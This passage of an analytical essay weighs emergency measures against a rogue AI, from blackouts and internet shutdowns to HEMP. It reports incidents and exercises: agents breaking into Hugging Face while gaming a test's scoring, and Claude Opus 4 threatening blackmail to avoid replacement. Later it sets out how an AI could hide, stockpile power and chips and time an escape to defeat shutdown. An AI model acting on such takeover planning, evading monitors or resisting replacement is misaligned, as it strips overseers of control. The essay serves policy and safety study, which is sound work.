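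Jehn and colleagues also modeled a loss of industry combined with the cold and darkness that soot from a nuclear war could cause. In this scenario, many countries lost 70 to 100% of their imports. The scenario is relevant if other nuclear powers mistake a HEMP attack for a first strike.

The harm from a power cut depends heavily on how long it lasts. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modeled how the United States' food supply depends on electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They estimated that if the grid recovered from a severe cyberattack within a few weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared the food fairly. A high-altitude electromagnetic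 pulse that took a year to recover from could cause widespread famine.

Other work is more hopeful about what people could do without industry. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could also get water, shelter, medicine and transport in the short and medium term. *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument, on the condition of "minimal preparation", to a world that had also lost most of its sunlight, where people might eat mushrooms and nutrients extracted from leaves.

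Famine could still happen even if these findings are correct. They are estimates of how much food people could produce if they organized well, but in the first months of a blackout most people would have neither the tools nor the instructions to do so. A rogue AI could make organizing harder by spreading false instructions or attacking relief convoys' communications, and none of these studies covers that possibility.

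### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

American officials and campaigners have often warned that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of the US population. The number became prominent at a congressional hearing on 10 July 2008. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes the exchange between Representative Roscoe Bartlett and William Graham, chairman of the EMP Commission. Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before publication. In it, 90% of Americans are dead a year after an electromagnetic pulse. High Frontier's *First Truths* (2016) adds that only 25,000 people are left alive in the novel's New York City.

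Graham answered that the figure was in the correct range. He acknowledged that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, but reasoned that a basically rural economy might support about 30 million. His estimate is a comparison with the country's own past rather than a model of what would happen. It ignores better crop varieties and modern knowledge of hygiene, and assumes the economy would lose nearly everything it had gained since the mid-19th century.

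Later speakers repeated the number with less explanation. In testimony to the US House of Representatives (2014), Peter Pry said that a natural or nuclear pulse could kill nine out of ten Americans "through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, gave a Senate committee two estimates of the share who would die, two-thirds and 90%. Lowell Wood, speaking for the commission, said that more than a year without power would kill tens of millions of people, "perhaps a great deal more", and then said that most Americans would die. The commission's 2008 report called a pulse attack a serious problem but one that industry and government could manage, according to Militarist Monitor's *About the EMP Commission*.

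A shortage of crops alone could not kill 90% of Americans. The United States harvests nearly 400 million tonnes of corn in a typical recent year, which is about three kilograms, or roughly 11,000 calories, per person per day, though most of it now goes to animals, fuel and exports. Even if yields fell by 48%, corn alone would provide more than 5,000 calories per person per day. Deaths on the claimed scale would have to come from failures to move and prepare the food, or from thirst, disease and violence. Such failures are possible and could kill tens of millions, but nobody has shown that they would kill 90% of the population.

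The claim also assumes that the whole country would lose power for a year. The Space Review argues that areas outside the strongest part of a single pulse would probably have little equipment damage and could restart after a short outage. That argument, too, covers only a single explosion.

The Washington Examiner's *Warning* reports a claim that a one-day blackout would kill 574 Americans and a year-long one more than 200 million. Multiplying the one-day figure by 365 gives about 210,000, or about a thousandth of the year-long figure. The one-day deaths come from a lack of powered medical equipment. Nearly all the deaths in a year-long blackout would therefore have to come from hunger and the breakdown of society, which are the hardest causes of death to predict.

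The 90% figure is a guess popularized by a novel. It is a useful reminder of how bad a year-long blackout might be, but officials should not use it as an estimate. The crop and supply studies are better evidence that a long blackout could cause famine, though they don't establish a death toll either.

### Weighing the lives on both sides

A simple rule shows what officials would have to believe before a deadly measure made sense. It is only an illustration, and no government is known to use it. The measure saves lives on average if

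**p(q − r)H > K**

where *p* is the chance that the threat is real and would end in catastrophe if nobody stopped it, *q* is the chance of stopping it with the measure, *r* is the chance of stopping it without the measure, *H* is the number of lives at stake and *K* is the number of lives the measure costs. Without the measure, the AI kills p(1 − r)H people on average. With it, the average is p(1 − q)H, plus the K people whom the measure kills. Subtracting one total from the other gives the rule.

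Suppose all 8 billion people are at stake, the threat has a 50% chance of being real, nothing else would work, and the measure would kill 100 million people. The measure would then save more people than it kills, on average, if its chance of success is above 2.5%. If the threat has only a 1% chance of being real, even a measure certain to succeed would kill 100 million people to save an average of 80 million.

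A measure can also do more harm than good against a likely threat if something milder works almost as well. If the threat has a 50% chance of being real, the measure a 10% chance of success and the alternatives an 8% chance, the measure raises the chance of success by only two percentage points. It saves 80 million lives on average but kills 100 million people.

The table gives the smallest improvement in the chance of success, in percentage points, that would justify each number of deaths.

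| Lives the measure costs | Threat 50% likely | Threat 10% likely | Threat 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 0.00025 | 0.00125 | 0.0125 |
| **1 million** | 0.025 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| **100 million** | 2.5 | 12.5 | Impossible |
| **1 billion** | 25 | Impossible | Impossible |

A one-day worldwide blackout would be in or near the first row. Scaling up the eight or more deaths linked to the Iberian blackout gives about 1,100 deaths worldwide, and scaling up the claim of 574 American deaths gives about 14,000. The rule would allow a blackout that short even on weak evidence, provided it improved the odds at all. It might not, because data centers would run on their generators throughout. A blackout long enough to outlast their fuel could fall in the lower rows.

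K also has to include disasters the measure might set off. If a HEMP campaign had a one-in-ten chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people, that risk alone would add 500 million expected deaths. Against a threat that was 50% likely, the campaign would have to improve the odds by more than 12.5 percentage points. Vermeer's doubts about whether a HEMP would work make such a large improvement hard to believe.

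The rule also covers Vermeer's condition that a HEMP must hurt the AI more than it hurts people. If a HEMP crippled the responders more than the AI, q would be smaller than r, and the HEMP would fail the rule however many lives were at stake.

The rule's main weakness is that nobody could measure most of its terms in a crisis. Officials might be unable to tell a 1% threat from a 50% one, and whether the rule allows a measure often depends on that difference. Some philosophers would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. H would then be so large that almost any measure would pass, even if there were only a tiny chance that the threat was real. Counting only people now alive is a safer basis for an emergency power that officials could misuse.

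The rule above gives different answers from Gruetzemacher's threshold, which compares the damage from the incident with the damage from the response. Taken literally, his threshold would rule out a measure that would kill 100 million people until the AI had done harm on that scale. The rule would let people act before the AI had killed anyone if the threat was likely enough. Gruetzemacher's threshold also leaves out the chance of success, so it could permit a blackout after a terrible attack even if the blackout had no chance of working.

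Gruetzemacher's threshold has one advantage, which is that officials can observe damage but have to guess p. This makes it harder for a frightened government, or an AI impersonating an expert, to justify disastrous measures with an invented probability. He is also less strict about past damage when he discusses the most severe class of response, where he writes that the threat must exceed the catastrophic harm that the shutdown would almost certainly cause. A threat can include harm that has not happened yet. The two tests might work best together. Officials could use observed damage for mild measures, and for the deadliest ones require both strong evidence of a worse threat and a realistic chance of success.

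### Which measures to use first

If several measures are about equally likely to work, the less harmful and more reversible ones should come first. Vermeer's sequence of AI tools, an internet shutdown and finally a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) roughly follows this principle. He thinks a HEMP would be most relevant if the AI had a strong physical presence, such as robots. He argues for layering the measures because the AI might exploit the weakness of any single one.

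Adding power cuts and attacks on data centers to his sequence means dividing some measures in two, since switching off a data center is very different from bombing one in a foreign country. A reasonable order would be:

| Order | Measure | Likely harm to people | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Switch off identified data centers | Loss of the services they host | Yes, if the equipment is intact |
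| **2** | Split the internet into parts | Disrupted trade and some failed domestic services | Yes |
| **3** | Send hunter AI into the separated parts | Low if it works, widespread computer failures if it doesn't | Not reliably, if it spreads by itself |
| **4** | Shut down the whole internet | Tens of billions of dollars a day at first, then shortages | Yes, but with more difficulty over time |
| **5** | Cut power to regions or countries | Few deaths in the first hours, possibly famine after months | The power, but not the deaths |
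| **6** | Bomb data centers without the host country's consent | Few direct deaths, but a risk of war | No |
| **7** | Use a HEMP | Long blackouts and a risk of nuclear war | No |

Hunter AI comes after the first two measures because it would struggle to keep up with a rogue AI that could still copy itself freely. Hunter AI could start earlier if software companies sent it only to customers who wanted it. Digital vermin should come later than hunters because the vermin might be impossible to remove.

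How power cuts and bombing rank depends on the circumstances. Bombing an empty data center with the host government's permission would do far less harm than leaving a country without electricity for a month. Bombing one in China without permission could start a nuclear war, so it ranks near the bottom. A power cut also ranks lower the longer it lasts. Cutting power for an afternoon might be an acceptable way to stop a swarm of small agents, but keeping it off until people had found every copy could be one of the worst measures available.

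People could combine milder measures before trying a severe one. Switching off known data centers while splitting the internet would take hardware away from the AI and make that hardware harder to replace. Combining severe measures is more dangerous, since a country that had lost both power and communications would have trouble restoring either.

### Reserves that would save lives

Governments could reduce K by preparing people to live through a shutdown. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied it. He also mentions medicines, and heating in cold countries that rely on natural gas. He writes that no state has acted on the research on feeding people after a global catastrophe, though some countries keep emergency stocks for other reasons. Finland's state grain reserve, for instance, is meant to last at least six months.

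At 2,100 calories a day, one person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year. A year's reserve for everyone in the United States would take about 75 million tonnes, less than a fifth of the country's usual corn harvest. At $200 a tonne, the grain would cost about $15 billion, before storage. A similar reserve for the whole world would take 1.8 billion tonnes, more than half of a year's cereal harvest. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that storing much more food could raise prices and leave more people hungry now. Wealthy exporting countries could build large reserves fairly quickly, but the world as a whole would have to do it slowly.

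*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that large American food stocks would give the country time to expand production of alternative foods after losing all its crops, but it assumes that infrastructure is undamaged. A blackout would leave crops intact but damage the systems that process and deliver food. Grain in a distant silo would not help a city without trucks or mills, so reserves for a blackout would have to be close to people and edible without electricity. Cities would also need hand pumps, water treatment supplies and fuel set aside for food deliveries.

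Medical reserves would save people who would otherwise die from lack of treatment before food ran out. Patients could keep several months of essential medicines at home, though insulin needs cooling for long storage. Hospitals and dialysis clinics would need fuel deliveries that didn't depend on the internet. Even a battery that lasted a few days would help people on home ventilators during a short power cut.

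If preparation reduced the deaths from a measure from 100 million to 10 million, the measure would need to improve the odds by 0.25 percentage points, rather than 2.5, to be justified against a threat that was 50% likely. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it. He also thinks this could deter an AI from trying to take control, because the threat of a shutdown would be more believable. Deterrence would work only on an AI that expected to lose something by being shut down, and one with hidden copies might not. The drawback of greater willingness is that, at 10 million deaths, even a threat that was only 1% likely could justify a measure that improved the odds by more than 12.5 percentage points. In 99 out of 100 such cases, those people would die because of a false alarm.

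## Who would decide, and whether they could decide in time

Before using any of these measures, officials would have to decide whether an alarm about a rogue AI was genuine, and the AI could keep spreading while they did. Vermeer and Gruetzemacher both set this problem aside. In practice, different people would have to complete five steps:

| Step | Who would probably do it | What could go wrong |
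|---|---|---|
| **Notice that something is wrong** | The AI's developer, or the victim of an attack | The AI hides its activity, or staff dismiss a real alert |
| **Establish that an AI is responsible** | The developer, security companies, intelligence agencies | The AI plants evidence that points to a government or a criminal group |
| **Judge how far it has spread** | Cloud companies, network operators, governments | Investigators find only the copies that are easy to find |
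| **Authorize a response** | Ministers or a president | Officials disagree, lack legal powers or give in to threats |
| **Carry it out** | Company staff, utilities, armed forces | The order doesn't arrive, or staff can't tell whether it is genuine |

### Where each step could fail

Detecting a rogue AI depends mainly on its developer. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks, and that people can run openly available models where nobody monitors them. Monitoring also missed many attacks in a test reported by Axios, in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs, and there were only eight that it caught every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for real ones.

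If the developer misses the problem, the first sign may be damage to someone else, which can take a long time to appear. In 2020, Russian government hackers had access to the networks of American agencies and companies for up to nine months before one of the victims, the security company FireEye, discovered them.

Finding out who is responsible can be harder still, because attackers fake evidence. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained clues that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed within weeks that one of these clues was forged, but the United States did not charge anyone until October 2020, when it charged six Russian military intelligence officers. A rogue AI could also plant false clues. Investigators would also have to work out whether an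 AI was acting on its own or following a person's orders, and the two can look identical to the victim. The developer's records of the AI's instructions and actions would be the best evidence, but there may be no such records for a copy running on stolen computers.

Investigators could estimate how far the AI had spread by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two independent searches each find copies on 200 machines, and 20 machines turn up in both. The second search found a tenth of the machines in the first, so it probably found about a tenth of all infected machines, which puts the total at around 2,000. But the AI could leave some copies where any search would find them. If that made 150 machines turn up in both searches, the estimate would fall to about 270, however many copies remained hidden.

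In the United States, the president would probably have to authorize the most severe measures. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A leader with that view would presumably wait for stronger evidence before acting. Companies that stood to lose money would lobby against a shutdown, and the AI might threaten officials. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model often tried to avoid replacement by threatening to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. A rogue AI that had broken into officials' email could make similar threats against real people.

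Even a properly authorized order might fail. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Staff who know about such frauds might refuse a genuine order to shut down a data center. Many organizations also have no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The share was 79% in a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results.

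### A simulated crisis in Washington

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior officials on the committee that advises the US president on national security. Each two-hour run had two turns, set about a week apart in the scenario.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, hitting self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives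 are unknown.

Participants spent much of the first turn trying to identify the attacker because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would very quickly need China's help to lock down networks. It couldn't easily mobilize against China while asking for such close cooperation, so if it wrongly blamed China, it could lose the help it needed most.

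Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed participants toward more aggressive and disruptive action. However, they identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down selected systems, but they did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. They had no list of equipment to disconnect, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, such as energy and water. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. They still wanted ways to attack the AI, ranging from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.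 They also asked for backups of essential systems and a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government would need another way to reach companies and allies.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

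The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how they would behave. The organizers made attribution uncertain and asked participants to discuss it, so it naturally dominated the discussion. After a week of game time, they gave participants the correct answer, which assumes that investigators would succeed at something that could take months. Nobody's career or country was at risk, and no AI was trying to deceive or threaten the participants. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the other 33. Vermeer is also one of the report's four authors, so the report doesn't independently support his analysis of countermeasures.

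The finding that responses to different attackers conflict is more convincing than the other findings because it doesn't depend on how the participants felt that day. In any real crisis, it would be hard to prepare for war with China while sharing technical secrets with it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. FindLaw reports that OpenAI apologized and called the attack a "new kind of security incident".

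The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were likely responsible. It told the public the next day. Identifying the likely source therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, even though OpenAI had records of its agents' actions. An AI that doubled its number of copies every day would have 512 times as many after nine days.

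The agents' motive took even longer to establish. According to early accounts, they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended, METR reported that they seemed mainly to have been trying to understand how the test was scored. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted to know within days whether an attack was intentional, but this case suggests that real decision-makers might have to act without knowing.

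Containing the agents was easier than identifying them. OpenAI moved to contain them once it had identified them, and as far as is publicly known, it could have switched off the models at any point because they ran on computers it controlled. It didn't need an order from a minister. The incident therefore tests how quickly a company can notice and identify a rogue AI, but not how quickly governments could stop one that had spread worldwide. Every step would probably take longer with an entrenched AI, though a more destructive attack might attract attention sooner.

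OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. Axios reports that a separate AI now monitors the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI eventually aims to shut agents down without human involvement in severe cases. In August it also announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models.

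The 30-minute rule makes pausing the default, so staff who are unsure, or who can't reach a manager, don't have to wait for permission. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the rule could have prevented the attack. But OpenAI made this claim after learning what the agents had done, and a monitor can easily perform well on the incident that engineers built it to catch. The monitoring also depends on the agents writing down what they intend, and the rule covers only agents that OpenAI runs.

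### Who could order a shutdown

The United States has no law written specifically to let officials order an AI company to shut down a dangerous system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would create one. The draft is dated 13 July and already existed when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out, although Nairametrics calls the bill a direct response to recent incidents.

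Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to keep the ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut the whole system down. The rules would apply to a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offered it to others and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that one of these things had happened:

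- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement, although some reports give the impression that the three would share the power. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order itself,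 since the bill doesn't give the government access to the company's servers.

These provisions would make authorization fairly quick. Reporting would be slower, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would have had to report the attack at all, since the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but "other structured testing" has no such definition.

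In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills lapse. If it has to be reintroduced, its chances may improve, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and Lieu is joining the party's House leadership (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

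The AI Emergency Button Act, a simpler bill from Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it to the company. On 16 September his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it quickly. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software for analyzing prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that proposal because of the delay. Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

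California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that "super intelligences created in the US" would still overwhelm the country. The objection has some merit against a switch that covers only Britain, but ministers would still need to be able to disconnect machines there if an American AI had spread to them.

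On 25 September, after a summit between the two presidents, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents. This is close to what participants in the RAND exercise wanted. Either government could use the channel to send a warning or ask the other to disconnect a data center, but neither would have to believe the other or act on the message. A government that had just been attacked might suspect the other of causing the attack and blaming an AI.

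Few of these measures would help against copies that the developer no longer hosts:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | In a House committee | No, the company can stop only systems it still controls |
| **AI Emergency Button Act** | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate, introduced in the House | No, for the same reason |
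| **FRONTIER Act**, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development | Under revision in the House | No, though it could stop work on a successor |
| **Stop Rogue AI Act**, which would have a federal agency write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | Introduced in the House | Partly, if organizations used the guidelines to find agents on their own networks |
| **California's Senate Bill 53** | In force | No, it requires a report |
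| **US-China incident channel** | Announced | Possibly, if both governments disconnected machines at home |

A law aimed at computer owners would reach further than one aimed at AI developers, because a cloud company, for example, can switch off a rented server whichever model is running on it. The Kill Switch Act would cover some cloud companies that sell access to leading models, but apparently not those that only rent out hardware. Officials would have to rely on existing emergency powers for both data centers and power supplies, and might spend the first days arguing about whether those powers applied.

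### Automatic triggers and human authorization

An automatic shutdown would save the time people need to decide, and it would not depend on an official whom an AI might talk out of acting. However, nobody would be there to recognize a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

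False alarms would be common even with a very accurate monitor, because most AI activity is harmless. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000. That would produce 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one agent a year tried to escape, fewer than one alarm in 3,600 would be genuine. Pausing 10 sessions a day would be manageable for a company, but no country could disconnect its internet that often.

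The cost of a mistake should therefore determine how sure people need to be before they act. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *C* the cost of using a measure because of a false alarm, and *D* the additional damage from waiting if the alarm is genuine. Acting at once is better on average if

**p > C / (C + D)**

If pausing one company's agents costs $1 million and waiting for confirmation could cost $1 billion, acting at once makes sense when the chance of a real threat is above about 0.1%. If a worldwide internet shutdown costs $19 billion a day and waiting a day would cause $100 billion of damage, the chance would have to be above 16%. The calculation assumes that the measure would work and that people would use it anyway once they had confirmed the threat.

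American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to judge why prices fell, and trading resumes without a separate decision. But Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition, people may keep "crying wolf" over minor incidents until officials stop taking the danger seriously. An AI could exploit this by deliberately setting off alarms over harmless incidents.

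Automatic triggers make the most sense for pausing particular agents, blocking their accounts and isolating a few machines. These steps cause little disruption, and staff can reverse them within minutes. Companies can also make an agent's permissions expire by default, like the licenses proposed for AI chips. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests giving agents credentials that work only for a limited time. Expiring credentials wouldn't stop an agent that had stolen others or created its own.

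Humans should decide whether to cut power to a region, bomb a foreign data center or launch nuclear weapons, since a false alarm could kill thousands or start a war. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand what evidence they would need and who would act if a leader was unreachable. For intermediate measures, such as disconnecting a group of data centers, a named official could have the power to order a shutdown that would end after a few hours unless ministers renewed it. The time limit would reduce the damage from a mistake, but a rogue AI could wait for the shutdown to end, so ministers would need to use those hours to look for copies of it.

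## Whether a capable AI would leave any of these options open

Even officials who decided quickly could be too late if the AI had seen the measures coming and waited until they would fail. This is the strongest argument against all five measures, because it doesn't depend on the technical details of any of them. It goes as follows:

- A capable AI would foresee that people might cut off its networks, power or hardware, or send other AI systems after it.
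- It could behave well, or hide, until none of this would stop it.
- It would have enough time and access to prepare in the meantime.
- If people ever see it openly trying to take over, the measures are therefore already useless.

### Two versions of the argument

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the book's online companion, says that such an AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a rogue state's data center, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. It would also know its own weaknesses, and people's, better than people do. Another companion page, *Will there be warning shots?*, concludes that "Superintelligences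 don't give warning shots."

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. On those assumptions, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

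These AIs would mostly behave themselves while companies made more of them and gave them more responsibility. Karnofsky compares them to the population before a revolution, which doesn't attack until it sees a real chance of winning. He concedes that if their intentions became obvious too soon, people could attack or shut down the few areas with most of the servers. The AIs would therefore first need a "headquarters" that was safe from shutdown. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to work for it. He thinks running fewer AIs might not help, because a single escaped system could rent or hack into the spare computing power and copy itself.

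However, an AI would find it hard to outnumber people while staying hidden. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough for ten copies on Karnofsky's assumptions. His 300 million copies would need 30 million such chips, more than Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world, and around 30 gigawatts of electricity. A one-megawatt site that could pass for an ordinary company's server room would hold about 10,000 copies. That is still a large staff for planning sabotage or making money, and better chips and software would increase the number. To become a rival civilization, though, the AI would have to grow until it was hard to miss.

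### Foreseeing a measure and being ready for it

A capable AI would almost certainly know about these measures, because researchers have published analyses of them that a model trained on text from the internet could easily have read. Officials could still keep the timing and order of a response secret if they planned it in rooms without connected devices. The AI would then have to prepare for several possibilities.

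An AI that knew a power cut was coming would still need another source of electricity. It would have to prepare differently for each measure, and some preparations are much easier to hide than others.

| Measure | What the AI would need beforehand | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet shutdown** | Copies in every region, with plans that need little communication | Large file transfers, or satellite terminals in odd places |
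| **Power cut** | Its own generators, or solar panels and batteries | Land purchases, building work, fuel deliveries |
| **Destruction of data centers** | Enough chips at small, scattered sites | Orders for chips, or unexplained use of other people's |
| **HEMP** | Shielded rooms or disconnected spare machines | Orders to the few companies that specialize in shielding |
| **Hunter AI** | Secured machines, or access to the hunter's code | Unexplained changes to software, or a discovered break-in |

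An AI could make eradication nearly impossible early on, because storing spare copies takes few resources and leaves little trace. It would need far longer to become able to run on a large scale without relying on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Containment might therefore still work long after eradication was no longer realistic.

### Why an AI might not wait

Waiting is safe for an AI only if nobody discovers its preparations. If the risk of discovery were 5% a month, it would have a 54% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two. At 1% a month, its chance of staying hidden for two years would be 79%. Nobody knows the real risk. Even people who discovered the preparations might not act. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, companies that saw their models planning to steal their own weights dismissed the incidents for reasons such as the model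 being too incompetent to succeed or the test being too artificial.

An AI might also run out of time. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon, perhaps with a better-aligned model, may take large risks. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning today and would have a 90% chance after another year of preparation, but only a 5% chance of still being in use by then. Waiting gives it a 4.5% chance overall, so its chances are better if it attacks now. This pressure could be common, since companies often release a stronger model within a year.

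Replacement would matter less to an AI that had already copied itself out of the company, or that expected its successor to share its goals. It might have trouble ensuring that its successor shared them, because it would face the same alignment problem as its developers. Having already escaped would give it a better reason to wait, which makes the period just before an escape especially important for defenders.

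Other AIs could also spoil a plan that depends on waiting. Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate. In response to the idea that they would balance each other's power, he argues that only the total numbers and resources on each side matter. But AIs whose goals differ from people's may also disagree with each other. One might expose another to remove a competitor or to gain people's trust. Copies of a single model seem more likely to cooperate than models from rival companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran on OpenAI's models, so that incident is poor evidence about how rival companies' models would treat each other.

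Competition between rogue AIs wouldn't necessarily make people safer. If an AI feared that a rival would take over first, it would have another reason to attack early, and people might then have to fight several AIs at once.

A reader commenting on *That Alien Message*, an animated story about superintelligence, argues that warning shots are likely because many weaker and independent AIs will exist before and alongside any very capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might cause a disaster, but doubt that people would learn the right lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. They point out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory.

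### Predicting what people will do

An AI planning a takeover would have to allow for the decisions of many people it couldn't fully observe. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, the newsletter writer reggieraye notes that the number of possible solutions to many planning problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem, however intelligent the planner is. If people could respond in one of three ways at each of 20 points in a takeover, it could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways.

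An AI could plan against these measures without considering every possible human response. Chess programs beat every human player although they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. An AI could also choose a plan that works against most responses, such as hiding copies in many countries, without predicting which response people will choose.

Unpredictable people may be a greater problem for a capable AI. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that chaos has no predictable useful effects, so brains can't depend on it for anything useful, and computer code could work on the same principles as a brain. That may be true of human abilities in general, but an AI that reasoned as well as a president could still be wrong about what that president would order on a particular night. An AI that needed near-certainty might never find a good moment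 to act, while one willing to accept a 70% chance of success could go ahead.

### What an open attack would mean

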